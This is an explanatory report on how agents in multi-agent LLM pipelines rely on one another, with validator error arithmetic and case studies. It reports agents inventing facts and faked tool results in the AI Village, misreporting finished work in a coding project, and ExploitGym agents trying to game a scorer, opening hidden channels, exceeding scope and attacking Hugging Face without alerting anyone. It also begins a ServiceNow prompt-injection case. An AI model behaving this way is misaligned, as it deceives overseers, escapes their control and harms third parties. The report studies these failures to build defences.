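Mao and colleagues tried three defences, all with Minimax-M3 as the orchestrator. One hides the labels by replacing names with neutral letters and removing any mention of the models from the replies. Another has the harness attest that each subagent runs on the provider and model named in its label. The third blocks each change to files or systems until the subagent has completed a read-only check.

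Final harm runs from 0 to 100, and lower is better.

| Harness | No defence | Hidden labels | Attested labels | Forced check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 17.6 | 18.1 | 24.1 | 17.3 |
| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 14.4 | 16.9 | 17.7 |
| Pi | 20.6 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 21.6 |

Attested labels raised final harm in all three harnesses, although the increase of 0.2 points in OpenClaw is too small to mean much. Mao and colleagues conclude that attestation makes the label more credible without making the subagent safer. This could happen because the risky subagent runs a genuine model with a bad private instruction, and the attestation covers only the model. In Pi, however, six of the eight measures improved with attestation, including the one for missed security risks.

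Hiding labels improved 20 of 24 results (eight measures in each of three harnesses). Orchestrators missed fewer risks and revised their conclusions more readily when new evidence arrived. But final harm rose slightly in OpenCode and Pi, so hiding labels seems to improve the process more reliably than the outcome.

Another result raises doubts about how much the labels matter. One of the eight measures scores how much authority went to subagents that the evidence did not support. Hiding the labels lowered this score by at most 0.4 points out of 100. The score was already close to 5 without any defence, so it had little room to fall, but it should have started higher if the labels had a large effect on Minimax-M3.

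The forced check improved six of eight measures in OpenCode and Pi but only two in OpenClaw, where few safer responses reached the orchestrator. It also increased the average task time in OpenCode from 153 to 341 seconds. The rule has a weakness, because the subagent that would make a change can carry out the required check itself. A deceived payment agent could satisfy the rule by rereading the fraudulent invoice.

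### A judge that could see the labels

The 27,826 runs were scored automatically, mostly by a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The researchers compared its scores with those of human experts on 96 runs. In all but seven cases (92.7% agreement), the model and the experts agreed on whether a risky response had kept control after a contradiction.

That is good agreement for a judgment of this kind, but the event may be rare. If 760 is the right count of flagged runs, about 270 of the 760 would be false positives if the judge wrongly flagged just 1% of the other runs.

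When the judge assessed whether the orchestrator had given authority to the right subagent, it saw the same labels as the orchestrator, though it scored the subagents' individual replies without them. If names sway language models, they may have swayed the judge. The order of calls is more reliable because ordinary code extracted it from the logs. The finding that false labels moved the risky subagent into the first call therefore doesn't depend on the judge, although the changes in the pool could still have affected that finding.

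### Whether identity tiers survive

TrustFork's attestation identifies a model and its provider, while Hood's Verified tier identifies the registered agent and, with a domain check, an organisation. The experiment therefore does not test Hood's tiers directly. Neither check covers the private instructions or poisoned page that may be steering the agent, so a Verified agent from an honest supplier can still pass on a false account number if someone has deceived it.

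Identity tiers still help establish who is answerable. If a supplier's agent agrees to a price and then denies it, the buyer needs to know which company to hold to the deal. A company may also reasonably refuse all payment requests from agents with no proven owner. These decisions concern permissions and liability, and they don't require believing the agent's answers.

Identity is sometimes also evidence about whether an answer is correct. A valid signature from a supplier nearly settles whether a message came from that supplier. A model's name can help too, because a frontier model usually solves hard problems more often than a small one does. TrustFork could not show this benefit clearly, because the researchers gave the risky goal to a subagent regardless of how capable its model was. An orchestrator that ignored the labels therefore lost no information about which subagent was dangerous.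 In a real pipeline, hiding the labels might lead the orchestrator to give difficult work to a weak model.

A company can get most of the benefit of both approaches by letting the harness use each subagent's identity and hiding it from the orchestrator when it compares answers. The harness would apply the right permissions based on the company and model behind each subagent, and log everything. It could also send difficult tasks to a stronger model. When two answers conflict, the orchestrator would see only "A" and "B" and the evidence for each. TrustFork's version of hidden labels already works partly this way, since the harness keeps the true names while the orchestrator sees letters.

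In the invoice pipeline, a supplier's Verified agent might report a new bank account. Its tier identifies who is making the request and justifies opening a case. The validator would still find that the account doesn't match the supplier register, and a person would then call the supplier on the number already on file. If the supplier's agent has been hijacked, its signature will still be valid, and of these steps only the phone call would reveal the fraud.

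## Planner, executor and critic: how much a validator's approval is worth

In the invoice pipeline, the harness releases a payment once the validator approves it, so the company needs to know how often approved payments are wrong. That rate depends as much on the agents before the validator as on the validator.

### Tracing a wrong answer to one agent

*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) studied chains of three language models answering multiple-choice questions. The planner answered first, the executor answered after seeing the planner's answer, and the critic saw both answers before giving the final one. The planner did not plan, despite its name, so the study is about which model should answer first.

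The 673 questions covered programming, logic and standardised exams such as the SAT. Barrak used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Claude model, which the paper calls Claude 3.5 Sonnet in one place and Claude Sonnet 4 in another. All of these are well behind the best models of 2026.

Each question had a known answer, so Barrak could check whether the answer was right after each agent in the chain. Barrak counted a change from wrong to right as a repair and a change from right to wrong as a harm. If the final answer was wrong, Barrak blamed the last agent that had turned a right answer into a wrong one. If all three agents were wrong, Barrak blamed the planner, even though the executor and the critic had each missed a chance to correct the mistake.

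| Planner | Wrong first answers, exams | Programming | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.4% | 0.8% | 15.2% |
| Claude | 13.4% | 3.9% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 40.5% | 11.0% | 28.6% |

Barrak concludes that the planner matters most and recommends Gemini as planner, Claude as executor and GPT-4o as critic. But that team only matched Gemini alone on the exam questions (92.4%) and programming (99.2%), and scored slightly lower on logic (83.8% against 84.5%). Barrak estimates that such pipelines cost two to three times as much as a single model.

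Later agents repaired many errors. GPT-4o gave 213 wrong first answers to exam questions across two pipelines, but only about 84 of the final answers were wrong. It is harder to tell which models repaired errors well.

| Model | Repaired as executor | Harmed as executor | Repaired as critic | Harmed as critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.27% | 0.25% | 2.66% | 0.25% |
| Claude | 10.01% | 0.25% | 3.04% | 1.90% |
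| GPT-4o | 2.28% | 1.33% | 5.20% | 0.89% |

These percentages appear to be shares of all exam questions, not of the wrong answers each agent received, so an agent that follows a weak planner has more errors to repair and gets a higher rate. As executor, Claude followed GPT-4o in one of its three pipelines, while Gemini never did. If each planner made errors at its average rate in every pipeline, Claude repaired about half of the wrong answers it received, Gemini about one in seven and GPT-4o about one in twelve. Gemini's figure may also be low because it was checking its own first answer in two of its three pipelines.

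Barrak also credits structured handovers, in which each agent passes on its answer in a fixed format, with large gains in accuracy. With three copies of Claude, accuracy on programming rose from 61.4% in a simple chain to 97.6% in a structured one. However, about 96% of Claude's first answers in the structured pipelines were right before any other agent had seen the question, while the same model scored only 53.5% in the single-model test. The gain therefore probably comes mostly from a difference in the prompt or the answer format, not from agents checking one another.

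### Where the strongest model belongs

Newer experiments do not support a general rule that the strongest model should go first. Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, tried all 16 ways of assigning four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to the roles of planner and executor. In this study, the planner did plan. On software repairs, GPT-5.4 planning for the cheaper MiniMax-M2.7 scored 44 points higher than single-model teams would have for the same money, but 8 points lower when the two models swapped roles. On questions about financial documents, the assignment hardly mattered because all four models were about equally good.

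Across the five kinds of task, some teams gained more from a better planner and others from a better executor. The executor typically cost six times as much to run as the planner, because it has to read the results of every tool call. If planning is the problem, upgrading the planner is therefore the cheaper option.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite of Barrak's rule in a web-research task. Teams with strong subagents and a weak orchestrator did better than teams with a strong orchestrator and weak subagents, and this held for models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

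It may also make sense to use the strongest model as the judge. In the design that *VReAct* (2026) proposes, the judge makes one or two model calls for each part of a task, while the executor makes seven to thirteen, so pairing a strong judge with a weaker executor would add little cost. The pilot did not test this pairing, because it used the same model for both roles.

A company can settle the question for its own pipeline by replacing one agent at a time and counting errors. In the invoice pipeline, a stronger orchestrator would prevent few errors if most of them occur when the reader agent misreads scanned invoices.

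### Validators that approve bad work

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) analysed seven multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks and sorted their failures into types. Checking problems made up 23.5% of the failures. In 8.2% of all failures the check was missing or incomplete, in 9.1% it reached the wrong verdict, and in 6.2% the system stopped too early.

Many of the verifiers checked only superficial properties of the work. In the invoice pipeline, such a verifier would confirm that every field of the form is filled in without checking whether the company owes the money. When Cemri and colleagues added a check against the task's overall goal to one system, its success rate rose by 15.6%. Their models were from the GPT-4o era, but the problem persists in newer ones. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), agents running on Gemini 3 Flash wrongly validated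 something in 66% of their failed runs and 14% of their successful ones.

Nobody seems to have repeated Barrak's experiment with newer models. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) came closest. It put a planner, an executor and a verifier in separate containers, so that only the executor could edit the work and the executor never saw the full requirements. The verifier could read the requirements and the executor's evidence before giving a verdict. An ordinary program then graded the result.

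The verifiers approved 49.4% of the submissions that failed the grader and rejected less than 19% of those that passed. The rate of wrongful approval ranged from 36% for GPT-5.4 Mini to 77% for Gemini 3 Flash. These are small models, so a stronger verifier might do better.

Some verifiers approved the work without looking at the evidence. Others repeated the executor's claim that it had finished. Many runs ended with no verdict, and counting those as failures to approve lowers the 49.4% to 22.3%. A harness that holds every action until it receives an approval would get the lower figure, but many tasks would stall.

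It is less clear whether the verifiers helped overall. In a test on 155 tasks with Gemini 3 Flash in every role, removing the verifier raised the average partial score by 5.5 points. *Global Coherence* (2026) reanalyses the published runs of six models on 28 of the tasks and finds that removing the verifier lowered the pass rate by 11 to 12 points.

The two results come from different models, tasks and scores. The default grader also requires a signed-off verdict, which single agents often omitted. In the reanalysis, a full team passed 35.4% of tasks and a fully informed single agent passed 15.9%. When a missing sign-off no longer counted as a failure, the rates were 36.0% and 31.1%. A team without a verifier has no agent to sign off, so the same rule may have made verifiers look more useful than they were.

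A validator can also notice a mistake without stopping it, for example by logging an accurate warning about a payment that the harness then sends anyway. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists this failure as "detection without consequence".

### The share of approved work that is wrong

Three rates determine how far to rely on an approval. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong before the check, *d* the share of wrong outputs that the validator rejects (the detection rate), and *f* the share of correct outputs that it rejects (the false-alarm rate).

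A wrong output gets through if the validator misses it, so wrong approved outputs make up *e*(1 − *d*) of the total. Correct approved outputs make up (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*). The share of approved outputs that are wrong is therefore:

*e*(1 − *d*) / [*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)]

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 proposed payments are wrong, and the validator has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It blocks 80 of the wrong payments and approves the other 20. It also blocks 45 of the 900 correct payments and approves the other 855. Of the 875 approved payments, 20 (2.3%) are wrong.

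If the detection rate is only 40%, the validator misses 60 wrong payments, and 6.6% of the approved ones are wrong. This is a modest improvement on the 10% that would be wrong with no check.

How much a validator's approval is worth depends on how often the earlier agents make mistakes. If a validator catches 80% of errors and wrongly rejects 5% of correct outputs, 0.4% of the outputs it approves are wrong when the earlier agents make mistakes 2% of the time, and 17% are wrong when they make mistakes half the time. TeamBench's tasks were much harder than in either case, and even the best mixed team passed only about 27% of them. If three quarters of the work is wrong, and a validator misses 49.4% of the errors and wrongly rejects up to 19% of the correct work, 60–65% of the work it approves is wrong.

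A company therefore needs to reassess a validator's trust tier whenever the executor changes. It also needs to know all three rates, and it can measure *d* and *f* only on cases where it knows the right answer. Planted errors would work for this, as they do for testing human reviewers.

Where the check happens also matters, because an agent can make a new mistake after it. In the mathematical model in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026), a check catches errors that an agent inherits from earlier agents but not errors the agent then adds, so even perfect checks leave some output wrong. If the validator approved the invoice form and the payment agent then mistyped the amount, the wrong sum would go out. To catch that mistake, the validator has to check the finished transfer.

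The weakness of Barrak's critic is that it writes the final answer itself and nobody checks its changes. When Claude was the critic, it repaired 3.04% of the answers and spoiled 1.90%, which cancelled out more than half of the benefit. A validator that can only approve or reject a payment may wrongly block a good one, but it cannot change the account number.

### When a second validator misses the same errors

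Language models tend to fail on the same things, so a second validator will probably catch fewer additional errors than it would if its misses were unrelated to the first's. If they were unrelated and each validator missed 20% of errors, both would miss only 4%.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the earlier finding that two models, when both are wrong, give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. That figure is an average over pairs of 71 models that answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance.

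Suppose a second validator redoes the job and approves the result if the answers match. It then approves a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Suppose also that the 20 wrong payments the first validator missed are so hard that the second gets them all wrong too. If it gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, it approves 12 of the 20.

| Check on 1,000 payments, 100 of them wrong | Wrong payments approved | Correct payments blocked | Share of approved payments that are wrong |
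|---|---|---|---|
| One validator | 20 | 45 | 2.3% |
| Two validators with unrelated misses | 4 | 88 | 0.5% |
| Two validators with shared misses | 12 | 88 | 1.5% |

The table assumes that both validators must approve a payment and that their false alarms are unrelated. If they miss many of the same wrong payments, adding the second validator stops eight more wrong payments but also blocks 43 more correct ones.

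The 60% is only a rough guide to invoices, which are not multiple-choice questions. Two models may agree less often on honest mistakes, such as a misread digit, because there are many ways to be wrong. They may agree more often on fraud, because both read the same email with the same false account number.

Using a better model does not remove the problem. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies built them. Models from the same company also made more similar errors, which fits TrustFork's finding that orchestrators more often kept the risky response when the correction came from their own model family. Models that judged others by comparing answers with their own overrated weaker models, because they marked shared mistakes as correct.

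A majority vote can also fail because models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always select it.

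### Coordinators, delays and false alarms

An orchestrator that compares its subagents' answers before combining them is also a kind of validator. In a study of scaling, Kim and colleagues tested five arrangements of agents on six sets of tasks, with models up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the "independent" arrangement, the system joined the subagents' answers without comparing them. In the "centralised" one, an orchestrator cross-checked them first.

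The best-known result is that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised ones 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' logs, of the extra work that coordination failures caused, so they don't mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers.

The success rates differ much less. A single agent solved 46.6% of tasks on average, a centralised team 46.3% and an independent team 37.0%. A centralised team therefore failed about as often as a single agent, and an independent team about 1.2 times as often. In a statistical model that included the other coordination measures, the amplification figure had no significant effect of its own on success.

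A coordinator thus seems to prevent most of the loss that comes from splitting up the work, but on average the centralised teams did no better than a single agent and needed 3.8 times as many turns. Each team had to share the computing budget of a single agent, so some of its disadvantage may come from having less computation for reasoning. Results also varied widely by task. Centralised teams solved 63% of financial analysis tasks, which divide easily into separate questions, while single agents solved 35%. On planning tasks where each step depends on the last, the teams solved 28% and the single agents 57%.

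TeamBench found a similar pattern. Full teams scored 15.7 points more than a single agent on the fifth of the tasks where the single agent did worst. On the three fifths where it did best, they scored 7 to 10 points less. Kim and colleagues suggest that when an agent is already doing well, a verifier can redirect or overwrite work that would have passed.

False alarms are one reason a check can hurt a good agent. Suppose only one payment in 1,000 is wrong. Among 10,000 payments, a validator with the same 80% detection rate stops eight of the ten wrong ones but also blocks about 500 correct ones, or about 62 false alarms for each error it catches. A person handling them may soon start releasing blocked payments without reading them, which lets the eight real errors through as well.

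A validator can still save a lot of time when errors are common. A person who takes six minutes to check a payment would need 100 hours to check all 1,000 payments in the first example, but only 12.5 hours to check the 125 that the validator blocked. The company then has to decide whether it can accept the 20 wrong payments that no person sees.

### Sorting claims instead of agents

A company can also decide what to check based on the type of statement an agent makes. The software project inference-sim has a standard for its coding agents, *Agent Trust Boundaries*, that sorts their operations and claims into three tiers.

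| Tier | Examples | Check required |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | The contents of a file, search results, the output of a build | None |
| Verify-after | Code edits, new files | The code must build and pass its tests |
| Never-trust | "All done", "0 issues found", "review converged" | A person or the orchestrator examines the evidence independently |

The project adopted these tiers after three failures. In one, a subagent added a field to a data structure and reported updating every place in the code that creates that structure. It had missed two, where the new field silently stayed at zero. The standard now requires a text search for the structure's name after any such claim.

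In another case, a reviewing agent reported no critical or important problems, although its own review listed 3 critical and 18 important ones. The team lead accepted the summary without reading the review. In the last case, an agent declared after a single round that a review had converged, meaning no serious problems remained. It had not rerun the review to check whether the fixes worked.

All three failures involved an agent's account of its own work. To fix this, the project's orchestrator now checks the raw material, counting the problems in the review and confirming that a final round ran and found nothing serious. This is more precise than assigning one trust tier to a whole agent, because the same agent can produce a reliable search result and an unreliable summary of it within a minute.

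The project gives no error rates, and three incidents are too few to show that the tiers work. The trusted tier also has to be used carefully outside programming, because a tool can accurately report the contents of an email that is false. A search result is trustworthy only if it comes straight from the tool, since an agent that retypes it can leave something out.

In the invoice pipeline, a balance that the harness reads from the bank would be trusted, and a completed form would need checking against the original invoice. The validator's statement "I compared the account with the supplier register" would be in the never-trust tier. The harness could require the validator to name the register entry it used, and the harness could then look up that entry.

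### Which checks to rely on

Tests and schemas deserve the most trust, but only for what they cover. A schema is a fixed description of the fields and formats a message must have. A rule that checks account numbers against the supplier register, for example, gives the same result each time, but it cannot detect an invoice for goods that never arrived.

Many failures pass such checks because the output looks normal. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, about 75% of failures raised no error signal. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines agent-written software repairs that pass the available functional tests but are still insecure.

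Tests can also contain mistakes. *Veritas* (2026) audits the official test programs of six benchmarks and confirms defects by running deliberately chosen solutions against them. Most of the defects made the tests too lenient. Tests written by agents are more often too strict. In *VerifierBench* (2026), they were worse at accepting valid work than at rejecting invalid work in all 36 configurations, and most of the false rejections analysed came from tests that rejected everything. A company can find the worst of these tests by running each new one on a payment that should pass and a payment that should fail.

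The next best check is a different model, which can judge questions that no fixed rule can answer, such as whether the description on an invoice matches what the company ordered. A model from another developer is a sensible choice, but the company should still measure how many planted errors both models miss.

Approval from a validator that runs on the same model as the executor deserves the least weight, but it still has some value. With three copies of GPT-4o in Barrak's structured pipeline, the number of wrong exam answers fell from roughly 107 out of 263 on the first attempt to 60 at the end. Another attempt by the same model can catch a slip but is much less likely to catch a misunderstanding. *VReAct* argues that this is because a judge running on the same model has the same blind spots and is least reliable where the first agent is least reliable.

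The invoice pipeline could run these checks from fastest to slowest. The harness would first reject any transfer with a missing field or an account number that is not in the register. A different model would then compare the remaining transfers with the purchase orders. If that model times out or gives no verdict, the harness should hold the payment.

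## The AI Village and the Hugging Face incident: agents of equal rank relying on one another

Agents of equal rank often share files and messages with no validator to check them, so each agent has to decide what to believe. In 2025, four agents in a public experiment spent four days searching for a mailing list that one of them had made up. In July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found one another and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

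### The 93-person mailing list

AI Digest runs the AI Village, where agents built on different companies' models pursue a shared goal. Each agent has its own computer and internet access, and they share a group chat that visitors can join. In May and June 2025, the goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. The four agents ran on OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.

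According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, the trouble began when o3 mentioned a 93-person mailing list that it had invented. The exact number made it sound as if someone had counted the people on it. o3 then told Sonnet to look up the list, and Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file. The file was empty, but it was named "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93" after the story's title. An agent that saw the name could easily conclude that someone had exported 93 contacts and that the contents had gone missing.

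The agents also saved the claim in their memories, the notes they carry from one session to the next. AI Digest found that the other agents tended to take o3's statements at face value and write them down as facts. An agent that later read such a note would seem to remember the list itself, though it had only read a message from o3.

All four agents then tried to recover the list. According to the timeline in AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, o3 reported hashes for the missing files. (Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the timeline's summary, which AI Digest warns may contain mistakes.) A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, so o3 could not have computed one for a file that wasn't there. Finally, Opus tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox, but its version included the agents themselves and the project's help desk.

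### Why the corrections failed

Several people repeatedly told the agents that the file had never existed. AI Digest is still exploring why some information stays in the agents' collective memory and some does not, but the setup suggests a few reasons.

A correction was one message in a busy chat, while an agent's memory notes are part of every prompt it receives. Anyone could post in the chat, and some visitors used it to distract the agents, so a stranger's message was weak evidence. The empty file seemed to contradict the correction. Searching couldn't settle the question, because an agent would find nothing whether the list was lost or invented.

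An organiser later corrected a similar false memory, that responses to the sign-up form had been lost. He told the agents that one of them had probably hallucinated the loss and that all of them had then recorded it. This explanation is better than a bare denial because it tells the agents why they remember something that never happened.

Only o3 made the mistake and the other agents copied it, so using models from three developers did not prevent the problem. AI Digest found that the Claude agents hallucinated far less than o3, but they still spread its errors.

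The agents did catch another of o3's invented claims. When visitors voted on whether o3 should stay in charge, o3 reported a result in its own favour without checking. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* recounts that Sonnet looked at the votes and found that 9 of the 13 were against o3. Sonnet could check the claim because it had access to the tally.

### An agent that had seen the evidence

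In a later episode, an agent accepted a false claim despite having the evidence against it. Claude Opus 4.1 had built a tool that helps people find out which benefits they qualify for, and the agents emailed charities about it. Heifer International turned it down in separate replies to Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Opus correctly understood the reply it received as a rejection. Sonnet told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it, and called this "social proof".

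Opus recorded both its own rejection and Sonnet's claim in its memory. Over dozens of emails, Opus came to describe the tool as one that Heifer had validated and was deploying globally. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the tool.

Sonnet's claim was probably not the only cause. The same agents also invented users and testimonials for a puzzle game, and AI Village found no false claim from another agent that could have led them to do so.

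### Experiments on conformity

A controlled experiment can separate the influence of other agents from a model's own tendency to make things up. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) gave models reasoning questions under five conditions. In three of them, the model answered alone, after other agents had all given the right answer, or after they had all given the same wrong answer. In the other two, the model first saw earlier rounds in which the other agents had been right, before they all gave a wrong answer, or had been wrong, before they all gave the right one. Comparing these answers with those the model gave alone shows how often it changed its answer to match the group's.

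The models conformed, and Weng and colleagues tried to reduce this by giving them a more independent persona or asking them to reconsider their answers. The condition in which the others had previously been right is closest to a trust tier, because a good record gives an agent a reason to accept its peers' next answer, even when that answer is wrong.

*Too Polite to Disagree* (2026) tested whether agents do better when they know how sycophantic their peers are. In discussions among six open models, each agent received a ranking of the others by how readily they agreed with a stated view regardless of their own. This raised the accuracy of the final answers by 10.5 percentage points. Ranking peers can therefore help, but the usual tiers for role, permissions and autonomy don't measure sycophancy.

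### About 1,200 agents on one message board

The Hugging Face incident involved far more agents, most of them copies of one model. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well they can exploit software flaws. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents that got stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. In the process, they discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared software repository.

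Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the messages and about 1,300 transcripts for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of the three researchers work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of these agents took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased OpenAI model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

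An orchestrator soon emerged, though nobody had appointed one. The agent that started the board was running out of budget, so it handed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and much more budget left. The newcomer accepted the notes' claim that its predecessor had already inspected some source code, and decided not to check the code again. It then sent other agents hundreds of assignments. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with the newcomer.

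The notes also passed on the false belief that the scorer would read the agents' transcripts and reject improperly obtained answers. The agents had got this idea from a paper about ExploitGym. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's version had no such check. The agents had already worked out how to produce a passing answer without doing the task, so they could have submitted their answers and passed. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to get around the check they expected. An AI classifier examined 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and found that 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it.

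The agents were better at correcting claims they could test. When one agent predicted the next wave of resets in the agents' computing environments, others quickly showed that the prediction was wrong. After agents with memory to spare also reported resets, the agents dropped a theory that memory shortages were the cause. But another agent's wrong prediction persuaded some of the others to speed up their plans.

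### The group as an authority

The agents also looked to one another to decide what was acceptable. One noted that the attack was outside its task but continued, partly because it saw "peers doing it". Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World* quotes OpenAI as listing "agents adopting goals from one another" among the four patterns behind the incident. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they were so willing to take assignments from strangers.

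Peers sometimes restrained one another. One agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset. A second agent vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first obeyed. In another case, an agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came. At least one agent recognised the attack as malicious and decided to stay out of it.

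Wijk and colleagues found no agent that alerted a person, and only three to six that considered it. Some reported their concerns to the board instead.

Anyone could post on the board under any name, and on 13 July one agent admitted to having impersonated another by accident. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages, less than 1% of the total. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without verifying the signature. Even a valid signature proved only that a message came from whoever had first claimed that name.

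The investigators also had to rely on agents, because they had six days at OpenAI and could not read all the transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, even though it had also run some of the agents in the incident. The investigators found that it made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Their message counts are therefore more certain than their explanations of the agents' behavior.

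### Equal ranks and unknown channels

Tiers would have been little help to the agents in either group. The four Village agents had similar tools and no formal ranks, so a tier based on role or permissions would have put o3 in the same tier as the others. AWS's rule of applying the lowest tier in a chain changes nothing when every agent is in the same tier. Sonnet could have learned from a score based on past accuracy that o3 often made things up, but not which of its statements were false.

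Agents of equal rank can also gain unequal influence without needing new permissions. In the Village, o3 repeatedly volunteered to be in charge, and on the message board the agent with the large budget began handing out work.

Tiers also assume that the designer knows every channel between the agents. For example, the Australian report's tiers classify a link by who governs it, so someone has to know that the link exists. OpenAI had not enabled communication between agents in many of the training environments where the message boards first appeared. But the agents were allowed to install software from the shared repository, and this was enough to let them leave messages there. That permission would have looked much like read access on a list of permissions.

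Closing one channel did not stop the agents from communicating for long. On 6 July OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the repository, which erased the existing messages. The first of the new runs that Wijk and colleagues studied began the following evening, and within about 20 hours agents were communicating again.

A company can look for hidden channels by listing what each agent can change that another agent reads. In the invoice pipeline, the payment agent writes the payment log, and the validator reads past payments from it. The log wasn't designed for communication between the two agents, but if it has a comments field, a deceived payment agent could write "new account confirmed by phone" there, and the validator might later accept this as evidence.

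### Recording where a file came from

A record of origin could have revealed the problem with the mailing list on the first day. The harness would label each shared file with the agent that created it, when, at whose request and from what source. The list's label would have shown that Sonnet created an empty file at o3's request, with no source. Memory notes need the same labels, because "o3 said there is a list" is easier to doubt than "there is a list".

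The harness has to write these labels itself, because agents can make mistakes or cheat. Agents faked tool results in about 7% of the transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation, mostly in small tests. The labels also have to carry over when an agent copies or summarises a file. Otherwise, a bank account number from a supplier's email could reappear in a file called "verified accounts" with the validator's name on it.

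A label would not have exposed the false belief about the scorer, because it would have named a published paper as the source.

### Asking each agent before it sees the others' answers

A harness can also collect a first answer from each agent before showing it the others' answers. Suppose five agents are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. A majority of them will be right about 94% of the time. If four of them copy the first, the group is right only 80% of the time, although its unanimous answer looks more convincing.

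In the Heifer case, a blind first answer from Opus 4.1 would have recorded that the charity had said no, and the harness could have flagged the conflict with Sonnet 4.5's version. But the method has to be used early. Once all four Village agents had the mailing list in their memories, asking them separately would have produced four apparently independent confirmations. At that point, it would have been better to ask each agent where it had seen the list.

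Blind answers don't remove mistakes that the models share, and they cost more because several agents do the same work. A company could reserve them for decisions that are expensive to reverse, such as whether to accept a supplier's new bank account.

### Monitoring shared spaces

Monitoring does not depend on the agents' honesty, but people have to act on what it finds. According to CyberScoop, an internal team at OpenAI noticed activity on a message board in May 2026 and disallowed internet access that month. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff traced a 27 June alert from a monitoring tool to agents using an improvised board. The staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop, and the attack on Hugging Face took place two weeks later.

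Reading everything is impractical. The July board held about 63,000 messages, not counting files, and reading them at ten seconds each would take a person 175 hours. Many also used a dense shorthand that was hard to understand without context. Software can filter the messages, but a monitor that runs on a language model can misjudge them, as the investigators' own agents did.

Where agents should not be communicating at all, the monitor only has to detect that they are leaving text for one another, and does not have to understand it. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, so even a crude count would have triggered an alert.

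OpenAI plans to improve its monitoring and alerts, and to monitor the agents' written reasoning. Monitoring the reasoning could have worked in July, since many agents wrote openly that they were acting out of scope. A company could also decide in advance that such an alert automatically pauses the run and that a person has to approve the restart.

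## The ServiceNow case: a low-privilege agent using a stronger agent's permissions

Some vendors design their agents to find and recruit one another. ServiceNow sells software for running help desks and other internal company services, and its Now Assist agents can pass work to each other even if nobody has placed them in the same workflow. In November 2025, the security company AppOmni showed that a person who could only file support tickets could use this feature to read a ticket they weren't authorized to see.

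Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's chief of security research, did this in a test. The AI Agent Index classifies the finding as risk research, not as an incident. AppOmni has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells a product that monitors agents for this kind of attack, but ServiceNow confirmed that its agents behave as Costello described.

### Three default settings

One Now Assist agent can recruit another only under three conditions, and the default settings met all of them:

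- The language model supports agent discovery. Customers could choose between ServiceNow's own model and one from Azure OpenAI, and both supported it.
- The agents belong to the same team. Agents that a customer deploys to the same chat assistant join one team automatically.
- The agents are discoverable, which they become by default when someone publishes them.

Two background components recruit agents. One manages the flow of information and assigns tasks, and the other, called the Orchestrator, searches the team for the most suitable agent. According to AppOmni, most administrators don't know either component exists, so a company could be running a multi-agent pipeline that nobody there designed.

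### From a ticket to a stronger agent

Costello deployed two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents to a channel that only an administrator could use. One read and summarised support tickets. The other could read, create and update records in many tables. He then created a user who could file tickets but not read anyone else's, and filed a ticket with instructions for AI agents in its description field.

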